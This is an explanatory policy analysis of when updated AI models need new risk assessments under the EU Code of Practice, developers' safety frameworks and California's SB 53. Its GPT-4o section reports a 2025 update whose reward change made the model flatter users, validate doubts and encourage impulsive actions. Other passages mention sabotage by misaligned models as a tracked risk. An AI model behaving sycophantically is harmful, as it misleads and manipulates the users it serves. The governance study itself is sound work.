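Under an exception to the benchmark condition, signatories may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. Suppose each of five successive versions scores two points higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. The difference is always two points if the company compares each version with the one before, but it reaches ten points by the fifth version, which may no longer count as minor, if the company compares every version with the original.

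The rules on reference models make the second approach difficult, but may not prevent it. A version that skipped parts of the full assessment because it resembled an earlier version arguably can't become the next reference model. But the Code allows a similarly safe model to be assessed without outside evaluators, and it isn't clear whether that still counts as the full process. If it does, the company could use each new version as the baseline for the next. It would still have to decide each time whether the total risk was acceptable, so increases in risk would go unchecked only if those decisions were also poor.

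Even if no single change has undermined the original justification, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

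The first exception applies only if there has been no change, whereas the main trigger in Measure 7.6 requires a material change. Small changes that didn't justify an update individually should therefore appear together in the next six-monthly report. Six months is much shorter than the five years in the chemical rule. But the "similarly safe" exception could remove the check if the signatory is allowed to keep moving its baseline. The check also doesn't cover less capable models, even if many people use them. For those, the main safeguard is a duty to run quicker evaluations throughout the lifecycle, at points that the signatory chooses and justifies in its safety framework.

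### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act. The Commission expects them to explain how their own measures achieve this, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

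For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties, and it promised to treat signatories to the voluntary Code that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, order a model's recall and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine providers for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code. It does monitor whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a signatory's fine to reflect the commitments it has carried out.

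The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office expected these discussions to intensify after August 2026 and planned to use its formal powers when they weren't enough. The discussions may help with Measure 7.6, because companies and the Office can work out what counts as a material change before a dispute arises. But outsiders can't easily see the definition they use, because signatories send their full Model Reports to the Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

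## Developers' own safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had rules on reassessing updated models before the EU did. Each has a safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons. Under these frameworks, an updated model needs another assessment if it has changed enough, regardless of whether it is legally new. All three companies first used a numerical threshold to decide how much change was enough, and later replaced it with a judgement.

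### Anthropic's trigger, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, published in September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even during training. It also required testing every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

Effective compute measures how much training compute a model's performance would have required with older methods. If a better method achieves with 10^25 FLOP what used to take 4×10^25, it quadruples effective compute without increasing the number of operations. The European Commission's one-third test counts only operations, so it would miss this gain.

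To leave a safety margin with the fourfold interval between tests, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model just short of the warning level would then reach at most four-sixths of the dangerous level by the next test, leaving time to pause. This margin is reliable only if the tests can measure how far a model is from danger. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins confidently.

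The second version of the policy, also from October 2024, introduced a quick preliminary check to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to be comprehensively assessed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured by automated tests in risk-relevant areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company used calendar time because it had no good measure of how much those improvements added. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment.

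This version handled small changes fairly well. It compared each model with the last fully assessed model rather than the last release, so two updates that each doubled effective compute would together reach the threshold. But if one round of fine-tuning changed a model sharply, only the officer could require an assessment before the six months were up.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the formula. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a model in two situations:

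- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and sabotage by a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed publicly. It then has 30 days to publish.

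In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still described the same reporting schedule.

The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Small improvements can still add up across releases, because a release without a public analysis doesn't move the baseline. However, the analysis that moves it can appear in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, which Anthropic holds to a lower standard of thoroughness than its Risk Reports.

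The rule for internal models is looser on timing than management of change. The 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion about the risk, not when employees start using the model, so staff could work with it for weeks before an analysis appears. But publication isn't the only check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment.

The scope of the regular reports has also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) included internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Version 3.4 instead compares internal models' risks with those of any model in an earlier Risk Report. A successor similar to a powerful internal model already in a report may therefore not need to be included, even if neither was ever public. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale,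 fully autonomous research are always included.

Changes to safeguards follow a separate rule. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, version 3.4 lets it track the change and generally explain it in the next report. The company should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. By comparison, a chemical plant would have to review a change such as disabling an alarm before making it.

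In practice, Anthropic assesses more than these triggers require. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers a point release of one model, offered as Claude Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser ones. The company ran its risk evaluations on the looser configuration. Citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, it also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", a revision that a trigger based only on capability would not have prompted.

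### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2, published in April 2025, has no such threshold. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents for internal use only. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

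The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features. These changes require a new assessment if the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. This is the broadest of OpenAI's triggers because it can apply even when the weights haven't changed. It is also the closest to Measure 7.6 of the EU Code.

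The rule for incremental updates is partly circular, because a company has to test an update to find out whether it has unexpectedly increased the model's capabilities. OpenAI handles this by running automated tests first and reserving more intensive investigations for models that may have reached a danger threshold. This works for the capabilities that the automated tests measure.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. A committee of the board can overrule it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that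 a model is safe enough. Reviews at fixed stages leave less room for argument than a test of "unexpected" capability. But a released model has already passed those stages, so the size of a later change still matters.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. An updated version of that model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google DeepMind stops applying this test once it retires the model or releases a more capable one, so an older model could get less attention while many people still use it.

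The September 2025 framework requires a safety case before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach specified levels of ability in AI research. Internal governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of these triggers depend on a model becoming more capable, but OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused trouble by making the model flatter its users. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published within a week of the problem becoming clear.

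OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to the later stages of training separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

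The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a specific test for sycophancy. The company weighed the positive results against the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

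OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy, offer some users an optional early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

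OpenAI completed the release ten days after publishing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which almost certainly didn't require a full assessment of the update. The framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It had dropped persuasion, the category in the first version that came closest to covering the problem. The update also hadn't produced an unexpected jump in capability. The review that failed was OpenAI's ordinary product review, which the framework doesn't govern.

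Even Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, published three months later, might not have required a reassessment, because flattery doesn't necessarily undermine the case that a model's large-scale risks are acceptable.

### SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

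The report must include basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains this information.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to explain how they make that decision.

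SB 53 therefore gives legal force to a test that each large company writes for itself. A large developer must follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can change its criteria, but it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. Companies have a reason to keep their definitions vague, because a precise definition is easier to enforce against them.

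A developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a new report, but SB 53 doesn't specify which tests the developer must repeat. The report summarises whatever assessments the company's own framework required. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so those assessments would probably not cover another update that made a model flatter its users.

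SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards towards its threshold. If a company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and later adds 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1×10^26 makes it a frontier model. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, the provider's later training never creates a new model.

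SB 53 is less clear about downstream modifiers. The statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company doesn't become one by lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. It has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test for harder cases.

Anthropic keeps its response to SB 53 separate from its voluntary policy. Version 3.4 of the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definitions to other compliance documents. An event that triggers a new Risk Report under the policy therefore does not necessarily trigger a new transparency report under SB 53.

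New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Should the developer decide?

Critics objected early on to the loss of fixed numbers. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's rating after the October 2024 revision, arguing that the policy had replaced precise commitments with qualitative ones. Anthropic defends the revision by saying that quarterly evaluations forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, and that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. It cited one of its own evaluation rounds, which finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities.

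Other disputes concern which releases count. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI later added that the model introduced no new ways to interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. That is a reasonable argument for a lighter assessment, but OpenAI had published no safety report on GPT-4.1 that outsiders could check it against.

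Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its international safety commitments. Google, which had called the first release experimental, replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. SB 53 would probably now require a report at the time of such a release. But the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so releases labelled "experimental" could still be disputed.

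Developers' safety frameworks can still be ambiguous under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

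The case for flexible triggers is still strong. The GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered any of the early numerical rules, since it was a modest round of further training rather than a fourfold increase in effective compute. The best warning came from testers who thought something was wrong but couldn't measure it. A rule that let them demand a fuller review would have worked better than a compute threshold. But OpenAI already had the discretion to act on their warning and chose to release the update.

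A fixed timetable with room for extra reviews, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, avoids some of this difficulty because the company can't postpone assessment indefinitely by calling each change minor. Independent review would help with the rest. Version 3.4 guarantees an external review of a Risk Report only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when the report is heavily redacted and covers models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

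Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, along with evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. With that access, they could examine an update that the company had classed as minor, which readers of a published report usually can't do.
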